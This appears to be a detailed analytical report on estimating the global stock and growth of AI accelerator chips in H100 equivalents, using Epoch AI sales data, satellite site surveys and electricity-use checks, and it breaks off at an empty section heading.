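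In January 2026 Epoch AI therefore worked from buildings. Amazon had built two very large campuses for Anthropic, part of what it calls Project Rainier, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Madison in Mississippi. Epoch AI estimated the chips at each site from satellite images and Amazon's statements, then scaled up to all Trainium2 chips:

all Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

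It estimated that New Carlisle had 714,000 chips and Madison had 320,000 at the end of 2025, about 1.03 million in total. It assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of 1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.8 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI later published a simulation using these inputs, with a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

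Its first published estimate was higher still, at 2.5 million. Epoch AI noted in the database that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and in March Epoch AI adopted that number.

Most of the error came from the assumed shares. If the two sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 41% of all Trainium2 chips under the first estimate of 2.5 million, but 74% under Amazon's total. Multiplying the two assumed shares gives 42% at the low end of both ranges and 77% at the high end. The first estimate is therefore consistent with both shares being near the bottom of their ranges, and Amazon's total with both being near the top.

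Some of the evidence already pointed to high shares. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and used much more of it than Amazon itself did. TrendForce's *AWS's Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early '26* (2025) quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, saying that the Trainium2 business had grown 150% in a single quarter, soon after the Rainier sites began to come online. Growth that fast suggests the new sites held most of the fleet. Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives about 1.4 million.

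The site counts may also be too high, at least for mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that the two campuses then had about 750,000 Trainium2 chips online. Its revised timeline has Amazon receiving the same total by then, with about 300,000 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. For both estimates to hold, every Trainium2 delivered would have had to be at those two sites, but Anthropic had been using others before the campuses opened. The end-of-year count has better support. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center*, a Czech report that draws on Bloomberg, says that Anthropic's developers worked in 2025 to get more than a million Trainium chips running.

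In Amazon's own figure, "landed" could mean delivered or already in operation. The remark that customers had taken all the capacity suggests the chips were in operation, in which case the number delivered was somewhat higher. The figure also seems to describe early February, so it may include chips that arrived after the end of December. These two errors would run in opposite directions, and Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025, with a suggested margin of about 10%.

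The revision cut the Trainium2 estimate from about 1.7 million to 0.94 million H100e. That was a large cut for Amazon but equal to only about 5% of the world total that Epoch AI was publishing in January. Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, add little. Estimates for 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million of them, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

### Trainium3

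Amazon has not published a count of Trainium3, its current chip. Amazon (2026) said in April that the chip had started shipping at the beginning of the year and was nearly fully subscribed. It also said customers had committed $225 billion to Trainium, but those commitments run for several years, so they are a poor guide to shipments so far. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of the model it described in February and warned that its total might therefore be too low.

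Amazon's total installations give a rough limit on the number of its own chips. At the AWS re:Invent conference in December 2026, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that it installed an AI chip every 14 seconds. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, calculates that this is more than 2 million a year, from all makers. Nvidia's two-year deal with Amazon averages a million chips a year. If Nvidia already supplies that many, about 1.25 million a year are left for Amazon's own chips, or some 300,000 a quarter. The estimate is weak because it treats a plan for the next two years as the current rate of supply.

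### AMD

Epoch AI uses the same revenue method to estimate AMD's Instinct GPUs, which compete directly with Nvidia's. AMD reports one data-centre total that also covers its EPYC processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct's share. The best guide is AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for data centres. For 2025, Epoch AI inferred the share from remarks on earnings calls. It estimates that Instinct's share fell early in the year, when American export rules blocked a chip made for China and demand for the new MI325X was weak. The share recovered in the third quarter with the MI350 series.

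Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue for that quarter at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. It divides this by prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X and $22,000 to $30,000 for the MI350 series to get about 114,000 chips, or 0.2 million H100e. That is roughly a twelfth of Nvidia's shipments that quarter.

The split among models is uncertain here too. According to Epoch AI's notes, most of the 44,500 MI300A chips in El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024, and sales then fell. But Epoch AI's table lists about 52,000 MI300As for the fourth quarter and 110,000 for the year. MI300As make up a fifth of AMD's estimated computing power for 2024, so an error in that row would matter for AMD's total but hardly change the world's.

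### Huawei

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and instead combines other analysts' estimates. Most of the estimates for 2024 agree. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein each estimated 450,000. Only the *Financial Times* gave a much lower figure, 200,000.

The estimates for 2025 differ more, partly because Huawei was moving to the 910C, which has more than twice the computing power of the 910B. The last column below converts each estimate to H100e, counting a 910B as 0.35 and a 910C as 0.77.

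| Source | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most 154,000 |

Estimates from SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by only 15% in the number of chips but by more than 40% in computing power. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis because its work is far more detailed than the figures newspapers attribute to other analysts.

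The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, which would leave out those Huawei built with its stockpile of foreign parts. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. But even estimates of domestic output alone are higher than the department's figure. According to Tom's Hardware (2025), the bank JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025, enough for at least 300,000 910Cs, which use two dies each.

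Huawei's AI chip revenue, which Tom's Hardware (2026) puts at $7.5 billion for 2025, provides another check. At the prices in Epoch AI's database ($15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C), 800,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion, so $7.5 billion corresponds to about 400,000 chips. If Huawei sold only the Commerce Department's 200,000, the average price would be $37,500, almost twice Epoch AI's price for a 910C. The revenue therefore fits a number between 200,000 and 800,000 better than either estimate, unless Huawei charged much less than Epoch AI assumes or kept many chips for its own data centres.

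For 2026, Epoch AI (2026), in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimates production from the supply of memory, which is Huawei's tightest constraint:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity
- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory
- 320,000 950DTs, with 240,000 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 using smuggled memory

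The total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, matching the number of chips the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but computing power rises by only about two-thirds, because a 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, fewer than the older 910C. The 950 has smaller dies, probably because the Chinese factories that now make them can produce small dies with fewer defects. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, or $8,000 per chip, so the doubt about prices or volumes remains.

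### Cambricon

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs the Siyuan chips, publishes how many chips it sells each year. It sold 117,436 in 2025, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI used the 2024 accounts to estimate that the small chips sell for about 471 yuan each. Dividing the 2025 revenue from small chips by that price gives about 7,200 small chips, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, up from about 25,000 in 2024. JP Morgan had forecast 25,000 to 30,000 large chips for 2025.

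Cambricon's chip count is therefore better documented than Huawei's, and the main uncertainty is the conversion to H100e. At 0.26 H100e each, the 110,000 chips equal about 29,000 H100e for the whole year. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips. At the same ratio that would be 130,000 H100e, though some of the chips would be the more powerful Siyuan 690.

### Latest quarterly estimates

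The makers' latest figures cover different periods, so the rows below can't be added into a single quarterly total. Where only a half-year or annual estimate exists, the table gives its quarterly average.

| Maker | Method | Latest quarterly H100e | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's revenue divided by a modelled price | 2 million (July to September 2026) | Medium; the mix of generations and the split among Broadcom's customers are uncertain |
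| Amazon | Amazon's total for Trainium2, spread over time | 0.22 million (average, July to December 2025) | High for the Trainium2 total, low for each quarter; excludes Trainium3 |
| AMD | Estimated share of data-centre revenue divided by price | 0.2 million (July to September 2025) | Medium; AMD rarely separates GPU revenue |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates and memory supply | 0.22 million (average, 2026) | Low; estimates for 2025 differ more than threefold |
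| Cambricon | Reported unit sales minus small chips | 0.007 million (average, 2025) | High for units, low for computing power per chip |

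## From chips delivered to chips running

Sales estimates count a chip once its maker has delivered it, sometimes only to a server manufacturer that has yet to sell the finished machine. Other published figures are based on orders and plans, and few subtract chips that have since failed. People call all of these figures "AI compute", but they can differ several-fold.

| Count | What it covers | Example |
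|---|---|---|
| Announced or ordered | Planned sites and signed contracts | OpenAI's Stargate programme: more than 9 gigawatts (GW) by 2029 |
| Delivered | Chips handed over to a customer | About 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 |
| Installed | Chips with power, in service | About 15 million H100e at the same date, if installation takes three months |
| Retired | Chips that failed or that owners removed | About 7% of Nvidia's computing power by early 2025 |

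The 20 million is the total in Epoch AI's sales database, and chip designers sold more than 10 million of that in 2025. The gap is widest between announced capacity and running hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, 0.3 GW of Stargate's planned 9 GW was operational in April 2026. Contracts for rented computing also start slowly. In September 2025 the press reported a $14.2 billion deal, worth about $2.3 billion a year, between Meta and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was spending at a rate of at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of that.

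### How long chips wait

After delivery, somebody has to build the chip into a server, mount the server in a rack, connect it to power, cooling and the network, and test it. Epoch AI says detailed evidence on how long this takes is lacking. Its main reference is CoreWeave, which disclosed a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and had cut that gap to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter.

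When the stock is growing fast, even a short delay leaves a lot of hardware out of service. If the delivered stock grows by a factor g each year and every chip waits t years, the share in service is g^(−t):

| Yearly growth of the stock | 6-week delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2.5-fold | 89% | 80% | 63% |
| 3-fold | 87% | 76% | 58% |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. On the bottom row, about 15 million of the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of that year are in service, or about 75%, with a range of 11.5 to 17.4 million depending on the delay. Epoch AI's company-level estimates are similar, with 69% running at Google, whose stock grew about 3.7-fold that year, and 74% at Meta, whose stock grew about 2.8-fold.

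Assuming the same delay for every chip tends to understate how much of the stock is running. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service immediately. If the stock triples yearly, 56% of it would be running (all of one third, plus a third of the other two-thirds). Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 33%.

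Some delays also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025 cloud companies received racks of Nvidia's GB200, the first large Blackwell systems, and reportedly could not use many of them for months because the racks overheated. Epoch AI concludes that the share of sold computing power that was running was unusually low in the first half of that year. It knows of no comparable fault in the GB300 that followed.

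The other cause is a shortage of power and finished buildings. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was power. TechRadar reported this as Microsoft having chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. In the fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he put this conditionally, saying that a company that cannot finish buildings close to power "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". But he also said "that is my problem today", and blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings already fitted with power and water. His remarks are good evidence that Microsoft was short of places to put chips, but they don't show how many chips were waiting.

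The shortage of sites continued into 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI's Energy Bill Is Coming Due* cites data from the research firm Sightline Climate on 11 GW of planned data-centre capacity where construction had not begun, which it attributes to the grid. That figure is third-hand, and the chips for these data centres may not have been bought yet.

Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of sites would reduce chip sales, since customers won't keep paying indefinitely for hardware they can't install. By that reasoning, the rise in Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue from $75 billion in spring 2026 to $108 billion in the autumn suggests there was no lasting shortage. The latest quarters are weaker evidence than usual, because customers may stockpile for a while to secure supply, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They had a reason to do so in late 2026, when memory was scarce and new Nvidia prices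 were due early in 2027.

### Failed and retired chips

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that hardware failure had removed 7% of installed Nvidia computing power, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. The gap between those two numbers is easier to judge as a yearly failure rate. Suppose working chips fail at a constant rate f and the stock grows steadily. Then

share lost = f ÷ (f + ln g)

With growth of 2.5-fold a year, a 7% loss means that about 7% of working chips fail each year. A 27% loss means that 29% fail each year, giving an average life of about three years. That is the low end of the three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely, so the 27% figure is pessimistic but not unreasonable.

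Rapid growth keeps the loss small. The table applies the same two failure rates to stocks growing at different speeds. It also shows the share of all delivered computing power that is more than three years old, which is 1/g³.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Over three years old | Lost if 7% fail a year | Lost if 29% fail a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4% (1/27) | 6% | 24% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 7% | 27% |
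| 1.5-fold | 30% | 15% | 46% |

If the stock tripled every year and every chip failed after exactly three years, the failures would reduce the total by only 1/27. At 1.5-fold annual growth, they would reduce it by 30%. Growth is still closer to the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Leaving out retirements therefore probably overstates today's total by a few per cent, or by around a quarter if the pessimistic rate is right. The overstatement would increase if growth slowed.

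The shortage of powered buildings that delays new chips may also lead owners to remove old chips that still work. Based on Epoch AI's power figures for servers, one megawatt of computing equipment provides about 350 H100e with A100s, 690 with H100s or 1,210 with Blackwell chips in racks. A company with new chips but no powered building to put them in could therefore get about 3.5 times the computing power from a hall of A100s by replacing them with Blackwells. A100s are now a small part of the total, but the millions of H100s will also become worth replacing.

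### Finding the chips from above

Epoch AI also studies the stock by looking for the buildings that house the chips. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and recognise AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a measure of the power used inside it. The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and apply

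IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212.

In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. This range slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a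 building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, have no obvious external fans.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dataset covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. By 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI gets the 46% by comparing the computing power at the sites with the total from its sales database, so an error in the sales total would change the percentage without producing a contradiction. The percentage therefore doesn't confirm the sales total. The figure for computing power at the sites is not fully independent either, because at most sites the researchers know the electrical power but not the chips, and they infer the chip type from estimates of what the owner had bought one quarter earlier.

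Power is a cleaner basis for comparison. Epoch AI's dataset covered 96 sites in late November 2026, with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. Epoch AI had separately estimated from sales that all the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW. The sites that researchers had located by late 2026 could therefore power about two-thirds of those chips.

That is a minimum, because the dataset mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and misses many sites below 100 megawatts. It also includes few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map made from the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to what open sources can verify. The remaining third of the power could easily be at sites the dataset leaves out, but satellite images can't confirm this, so they can't rule out that a large number of chips are in warehouses.

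### The electricity check

If the delivered chips are running, they should appear in the world's electricity use. The comparison requires converting the power rating of a chip into the power of the building around it. One Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack works as an example, using Epoch AI's server figures and the overheads from its data-centre model:

- The chip is rated at about 1,200 watts.
- Its share of the server's processors, memory and networking brings this to 1,833 watts.
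- Other computing equipment in the building adds 14%, for about 2,090 watts of IT power.
- Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add a further 20% to 40%, for 2,500 to 2,900 watts.

An AI data centre needs 2.1 to 2.4 times the rated power of its chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure uses a multiplier of 2.5, so the chips alone account for about 12 GW.

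Reports often confuse the two levels. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave "over 10 gigawatts" for the world's AI hardware in January 2026, which fits the power draw of the chips without their buildings. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* described the 29.6 GW in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report as the installed base that researchers had measured. That figure is almost identical to Epoch AI's estimate for all chips sold, running at full load, which Epoch AI calculated from sales.

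The International Energy Agency estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, out of 485 for all data centres, as reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Over the 8,760 hours of the year, 155 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 17.7 GW. Epoch AI says the sites it tracks typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, since chips are sometimes idle or under repair. This implies that an average of 22 to 29 GW of capacity was in service during 2025.

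The chips delivered by the end of the year needed 30 GW, but far fewer had been delivered by January. If the power requirement doubled during the year, it averaged about 22 GW, or about 18 GW with a three-month installation delay. If it tripled, as computing power did, the average with the same delay was about 14 GW. So the IEA's figure implies more capacity in service than the sales data can account for, even before subtracting retired chips.

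Idle chips would make electricity use lower than chip sales imply, but the IEA's estimate is higher. This is most likely because the IEA counts whole data centres that focus on AI, including ordinary servers and older chips. Our World in Data warns that the line between AI and other data centres is not clear-cut.

The check is still loose. S&P Global estimates that all data centres used 788 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, while the IEA estimates 485 TWh. Our World in Data attributes 150 to 200 TWh of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes. That leaves 100 to 150 TWh unexplained, nearly as much as the IEA's entire figure for AI. Neither S&P nor the IEA publishes its method in detail, so it is possible that the IEA's estimate relies partly on chip shipments.

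Modern Power Systems cites an earlier report involving Epoch AI that puts AI power capacity in the United States at around 5 GW. This looks harder to reconcile with 30 GW, but timing could explain most of the gap. If the worldwide requirement was 10 to 15 GW at the start of 2025, the US figure would be a third to a half of it, which is low, but not extremely low.

### The 79 million H100s

Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, has published a much larger number than any of these. It states that the ten leading countries "collectively operate 496 major AI clusters" with the computing power of 79 million H100s, and credits Epoch AI's data. That is about four times the 20 million H100e that chip designers had delivered worldwide by the end of 2025.

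The total from a list of running clusters should be far below the number of chips delivered, as it is in Air Street Press's list, because companies don't disclose most of their machines. Electricity use also rules out the figure of 79 million H100e. Even if every chip were as efficient as a Blackwell, that many would need about 65 GW of IT power, or nearly 80 GW with cooling. All the world's data centres, including those for email and video, drew an average of 55 GW in 2025, according to the IEA.

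A total of 79 million H100e is plausible only if it includes planned sites. Stargate's planned 9 GW would hold about 8 to 11 million H100e if OpenAI and its partners filled it with Blackwell chips, so seven to ten plans of that size would account for the whole total. A graphic that adds such plans to working clusters gives a reasonable idea of what companies hope to build, but "operate" is the wrong word for it. If the delivered stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year from its level at the end of 2025, it would reach 79 million H100e around the middle of 2027.

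## How fast the stock has grown since 2020

Published growth rates for the world's AI computing power range from 2.3-fold to 6-fold a year, partly because some measure growth in the total stock and others growth in the additions to it, and partly because they start at different dates. Nvidia's chips have the longest record. Their combined computing power grew roughly 250-fold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, which is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months.

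### The published estimates

All the rates in this table come from Epoch AI, which published them between early 2025 and November 2026.

| What grew | Period | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed stock, after failures | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.3-fold | 2.2–2.5 |
| Computing power sold per quarter, major makers | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3-fold | 2.7–4.1 |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | none given |
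| Computing power sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 2.5-fold | none given |
| Computing capacity at 8 bits | one year, to 2026 | 2.6-fold | none given |

The Nvidia stock in the first row had reached 4 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e for all the major makers. That total left out most of the last quarter of 2025 because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to late October.

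Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that compares chip sellers, gives shipments for the whole fourth quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei, or 4.5 million in total. The graphic almost certainly uses Epoch AI's data, because its Huawei number is the same. Epoch AI's quarterly figures up to September 2025 add up to about 16.0 million after the later cut to Amazon's Trainium2, and adding the fourth quarter makes 20.5 million by the end of the year. The January total is therefore lower than Epoch AI's later figure of about 20 million mostly because it is missing a quarter, and little or none of the difference comes from growth in early 2026. In April 2026 Epoch AI described an error of about 1 million H100e in a related dataset as around 5% of the total, which also implies a total of about 20 million.

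### One growth rate for a surge and a slower climb

Epoch AI got the 3.3-fold rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. This works well if growth is steady, but the fourth quarters of successive years show how unsteady it was:

| Quarter | Nvidia (H100e) | Growth on the year | All makers counted (H100e) | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | | 91,000 | |
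| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8-fold | 534,000 | 5.9-fold |
| Q4 2024 | 1.24 million | 2.8-fold | 1.87 million | 3.5-fold |
| Q4 2025 | 2.96 million | 2.4-fold | 4.5 million | 2.4-fold |

Nvidia's shipments barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. In 2023 they rose almost sixfold. Epoch AI links this surge to the first version of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100. The 3.3-fold rate averages the flat year, the surge and the slower growth that followed. The 2.5-fold rate covers only the period after the surge, so the two rates are compatible.

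The table also overstates total growth in 2024, because the database counts AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips only from that year. Recorded sales by all makers rose from 534,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2023 to 925,000 in the first quarter of 2024, and these three makers' chips account for 232,000 H100e of that rise, more than half. This is why the table shows 3.5-fold growth for all makers in 2024 but only 2.8-fold for Nvidia.

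Epoch AI says the effect on the estimated rate is probably minimal, since the makers that enter the data in 2024 accounted for less than 10% of production in the first quarter of that year. In its own rows, they account for 25% of that quarter's computing power. Part of the gap arises because the January 2026 rows spread Amazon's Trainium2 chips equally over all four quarters of 2024, although You, Somala and Edelman (2025) write in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Trainium2 became available late that year. Without the Trainium2 chips, the new entrants still make up 18%.

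Nvidia is the only maker with coverage for the whole period, so a fit to its sales alone avoids the problem of changing coverage. Fitting the same kind of line to the complete quarters, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third of 2025, gives growth of 3.9-fold a year for all makers and 3.3-fold for Nvidia, so the changing coverage adds about 0.6 to the yearly factor. Epoch AI's published rate matches the Nvidia-only result, possibly because its fit included the incomplete quarters at the two ends of the data, which would lower the rate for all makers to 3.4. A yearly factor of 3.3 is a fair figure for the growth of quarterly sales between 2022 and 2025, but not for the growth of the stock or for any later period.

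### The weak record before 2022

For 2020 and 2021 the main source is an older estimate of Nvidia's installed chips. Epoch AI built it from a list of known computing clusters, the one behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The calculation had five steps:

1. Count the GPUs of each model that entered service in the known clusters, and multiply by a price to get the spending on each model.
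2. Compare this spending with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assuming that 80% of the revenue came from chips and that chips took three months to enter service. The known clusters accounted for about a fifth of the money.
3. Assume that the unknown clusters had the same mix of models, and scale up.
4. Convert the chips to 16-bit operations per second.
5. Subtract chips that had failed, assuming an average life of five years.

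The estimate for the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 4 million H100e, with Hopper chips making up 77% of it. The 90% interval, 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹, comes from repeating the calculation 500 times on random resamples of the clusters. It accounts for chance in which clusters became known, but not for errors in the assumed prices or lifetimes. Epoch AI varied those assumptions separately and got totals between 3 and 5 million H100e, with growth between 2.3-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

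After those tests, the growth rate looks more reliable than the yearly figures behind it. In the series, the computing power of A100-generation chips is the same in the second and third quarters of 2020, even though Nvidia had been shipping A100s since June. It then jumps tenfold in the fourth quarter, which suggests that the estimated worldwide mix of chips was based on only a handful of clusters.

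The two datasets both cover 2022 but disagree about it. The older one adds about 530,000 H100e of A100-generation chips during the year, while the sales database has about 230,000, not counting January. This is probably because they use different prices. The older method cut each chip's launch price by 30% a year, and at roughly $12 billion of chip revenue its result implies only about $7,000 per A100. The later method assumes $10,000 to $15,000. The two agree far better on the H100 generation. The older dataset has about 3.0 million H100e in service at the end of 2024, and the sales database has 3.0 million shipped by September 2024. Since both start from Nvidia's revenue, this agreement mainly confirms the price and the mix of chips.

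The older series also leaves out TPUs, which Epoch AI warned might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that Google had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100e at the start of 2024. The sales database includes only about 210,000 H100e of Google chips delivered by then. It omits TPUs from before late 2022, which would fill part of the gap, but nobody has published a count of them.

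Joining the older estimate, up to the end of 2021, to the sales database from 2022 onwards still gives a rough series for Nvidia. This series does not exclude chips that failed after 2021. The next table compares it with the database's total for all makers.

| End of year | Nvidia, with chips from before 2022 (million H100e) | Growth | All makers, sales since 2022 only (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
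| 2019 | 0.055 | | | |
| 2020 | 0.14 | 2.5-fold | | |
| 2021 | 0.34 | 2.4-fold | | |
| 2022 | 0.61 | 1.8-fold | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.7 | 2.8-fold | 1.6 | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 3.0-fold | 6.7 | 4.3-fold |
| 2025 | 14.0 | 2.8-fold | 20.5 | 3.0-fold |

At the end of 2022 and 2023, the column for all makers is smaller than the column for Nvidia alone, which is impossible for a true world stock. The column for all makers starts from zero in 2022, so it leaves out earlier chips and its early growth rates are much too high. By 2025 the missing chips hardly matter. The Nvidia column shows steadier growth, between 2.4-fold and 3-fold every year except 2022.

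The growth figures for the early years are less certain than the later ones. Halving the figure for 2021 would raise growth in 2023 from 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold, but would change growth in 2025 by less than 0.1. The growth between 2019 and 2021 comes entirely from the cluster list, and the slow growth in 2022 may be partly an artefact of the join, since the older series has 2.6-fold growth in 2022 and 1.7-fold in 2023. The average over the whole period is more reliable than the figure for any single early year, because errors about which year a chip arrived cancel out.

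### Why the stock lags behind shipments

Nvidia's shipments in 2023 were 4.1 times those of 2022, but the stock of its chips grew only 2.8-fold because chips from earlier years still made up a large part of it.

If the stock grew by a factor G last year, the chips added in that year make up 1 − 1/G of it. If this year's additions are a times last year's, the stock grows this year by

new G = 1 + a × (1 − 1/G)

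For Nvidia in 2023, G was 1.8 and a was 4.1, and the formula gives 1 + 4.1 × 0.44, or 2.8.

The world's stock tripled in 2025, so that year's additions made up two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will grow by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × ⅔, or about 2.7, from 20 million H100e to about 53 million. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.56-fold in 2027 and 2.52-fold in 2028, with the yearly growth factor approaching 2.5 from above.

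The 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 is close to this. Epoch AI's summary does not specify whether the figure is for the stock or for additions to it, but a rough calculation suggests the stock. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 60,000 H100e for every billion dollars of Compute revenue. At that ratio, its revenue for the first half of 2026 corresponds to about 7.5 million H100e. Google shipped about 1 million in the second quarter. If it shipped the same in the first, and the other makers shipped 1.3 million over the half-year, the stock in mid-2026 was about 31 million H100e, 2.6 times the 12.2 million of a year earlier. Additions in the second quarter of 2026 were only about twice those of a year before.

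### Slower growth or a pause between generations

That last ratio is lower than the 2.5-fold trend that Epoch AI fitted to the whole period since 2024. Epoch AI also saw some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Its data at the time ended with Nvidia's quarter to July 2026, before any Rubin revenue.

Nvidia's earlier sales give some support to the idea of a lull. From the first to the third quarter of 2024, when the H100 was a mature product, the computing power Nvidia shipped rose about 21% a quarter, or 2.1-fold a year. When Blackwell arrived, shipments rose 49% in the fourth quarter and 37% in the next. Growth then slowed to between 12% and 25% a quarter for the rest of 2025. In 2026 Nvidia's Compute revenue has risen 18% to 20% a quarter. If a dollar still buys about the same computing power, Nvidia's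 shipments are growing about as fast as they did in the months before Blackwell.

Google's shipments have also moved in steps. They were 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and still only about 1 million in the second quarter of 2026, then doubled in the third. Growth over the year was 1.6-fold when measured in June and 2.5-fold when measured in September.

New chip generations don't fully explain the changes in growth. The growth of Nvidia's fourth-quarter shipments fell from 5.8-fold to 2.8-fold to 2.4-fold over three years, even though the 2024 and 2025 figures both include Blackwell's arrival. In Rubin's first quarter of significant sales, from August to October 2026, compute revenue rose by about 20%, as in the quarters before it. Rubin could still speed up the growth of computing power if it provides more H100e per dollar than Blackwell, and one quarter is too little to judge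 by. The evidence so far fits a real but gradual slowdown, with growth rising and falling around that trend as generations change.

The stock grows only modestly less if additions in 2026 are twice those of 2025 instead of 2.5 times. It grows 2.3-fold and ends the year at about 47 million H100e, compared with 53 million in the faster case. On the same two paths, the stock is roughly 43 or 48 million on 24 November 2026, when Epoch AI last updated its sales database.

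### A forecast from April 2025

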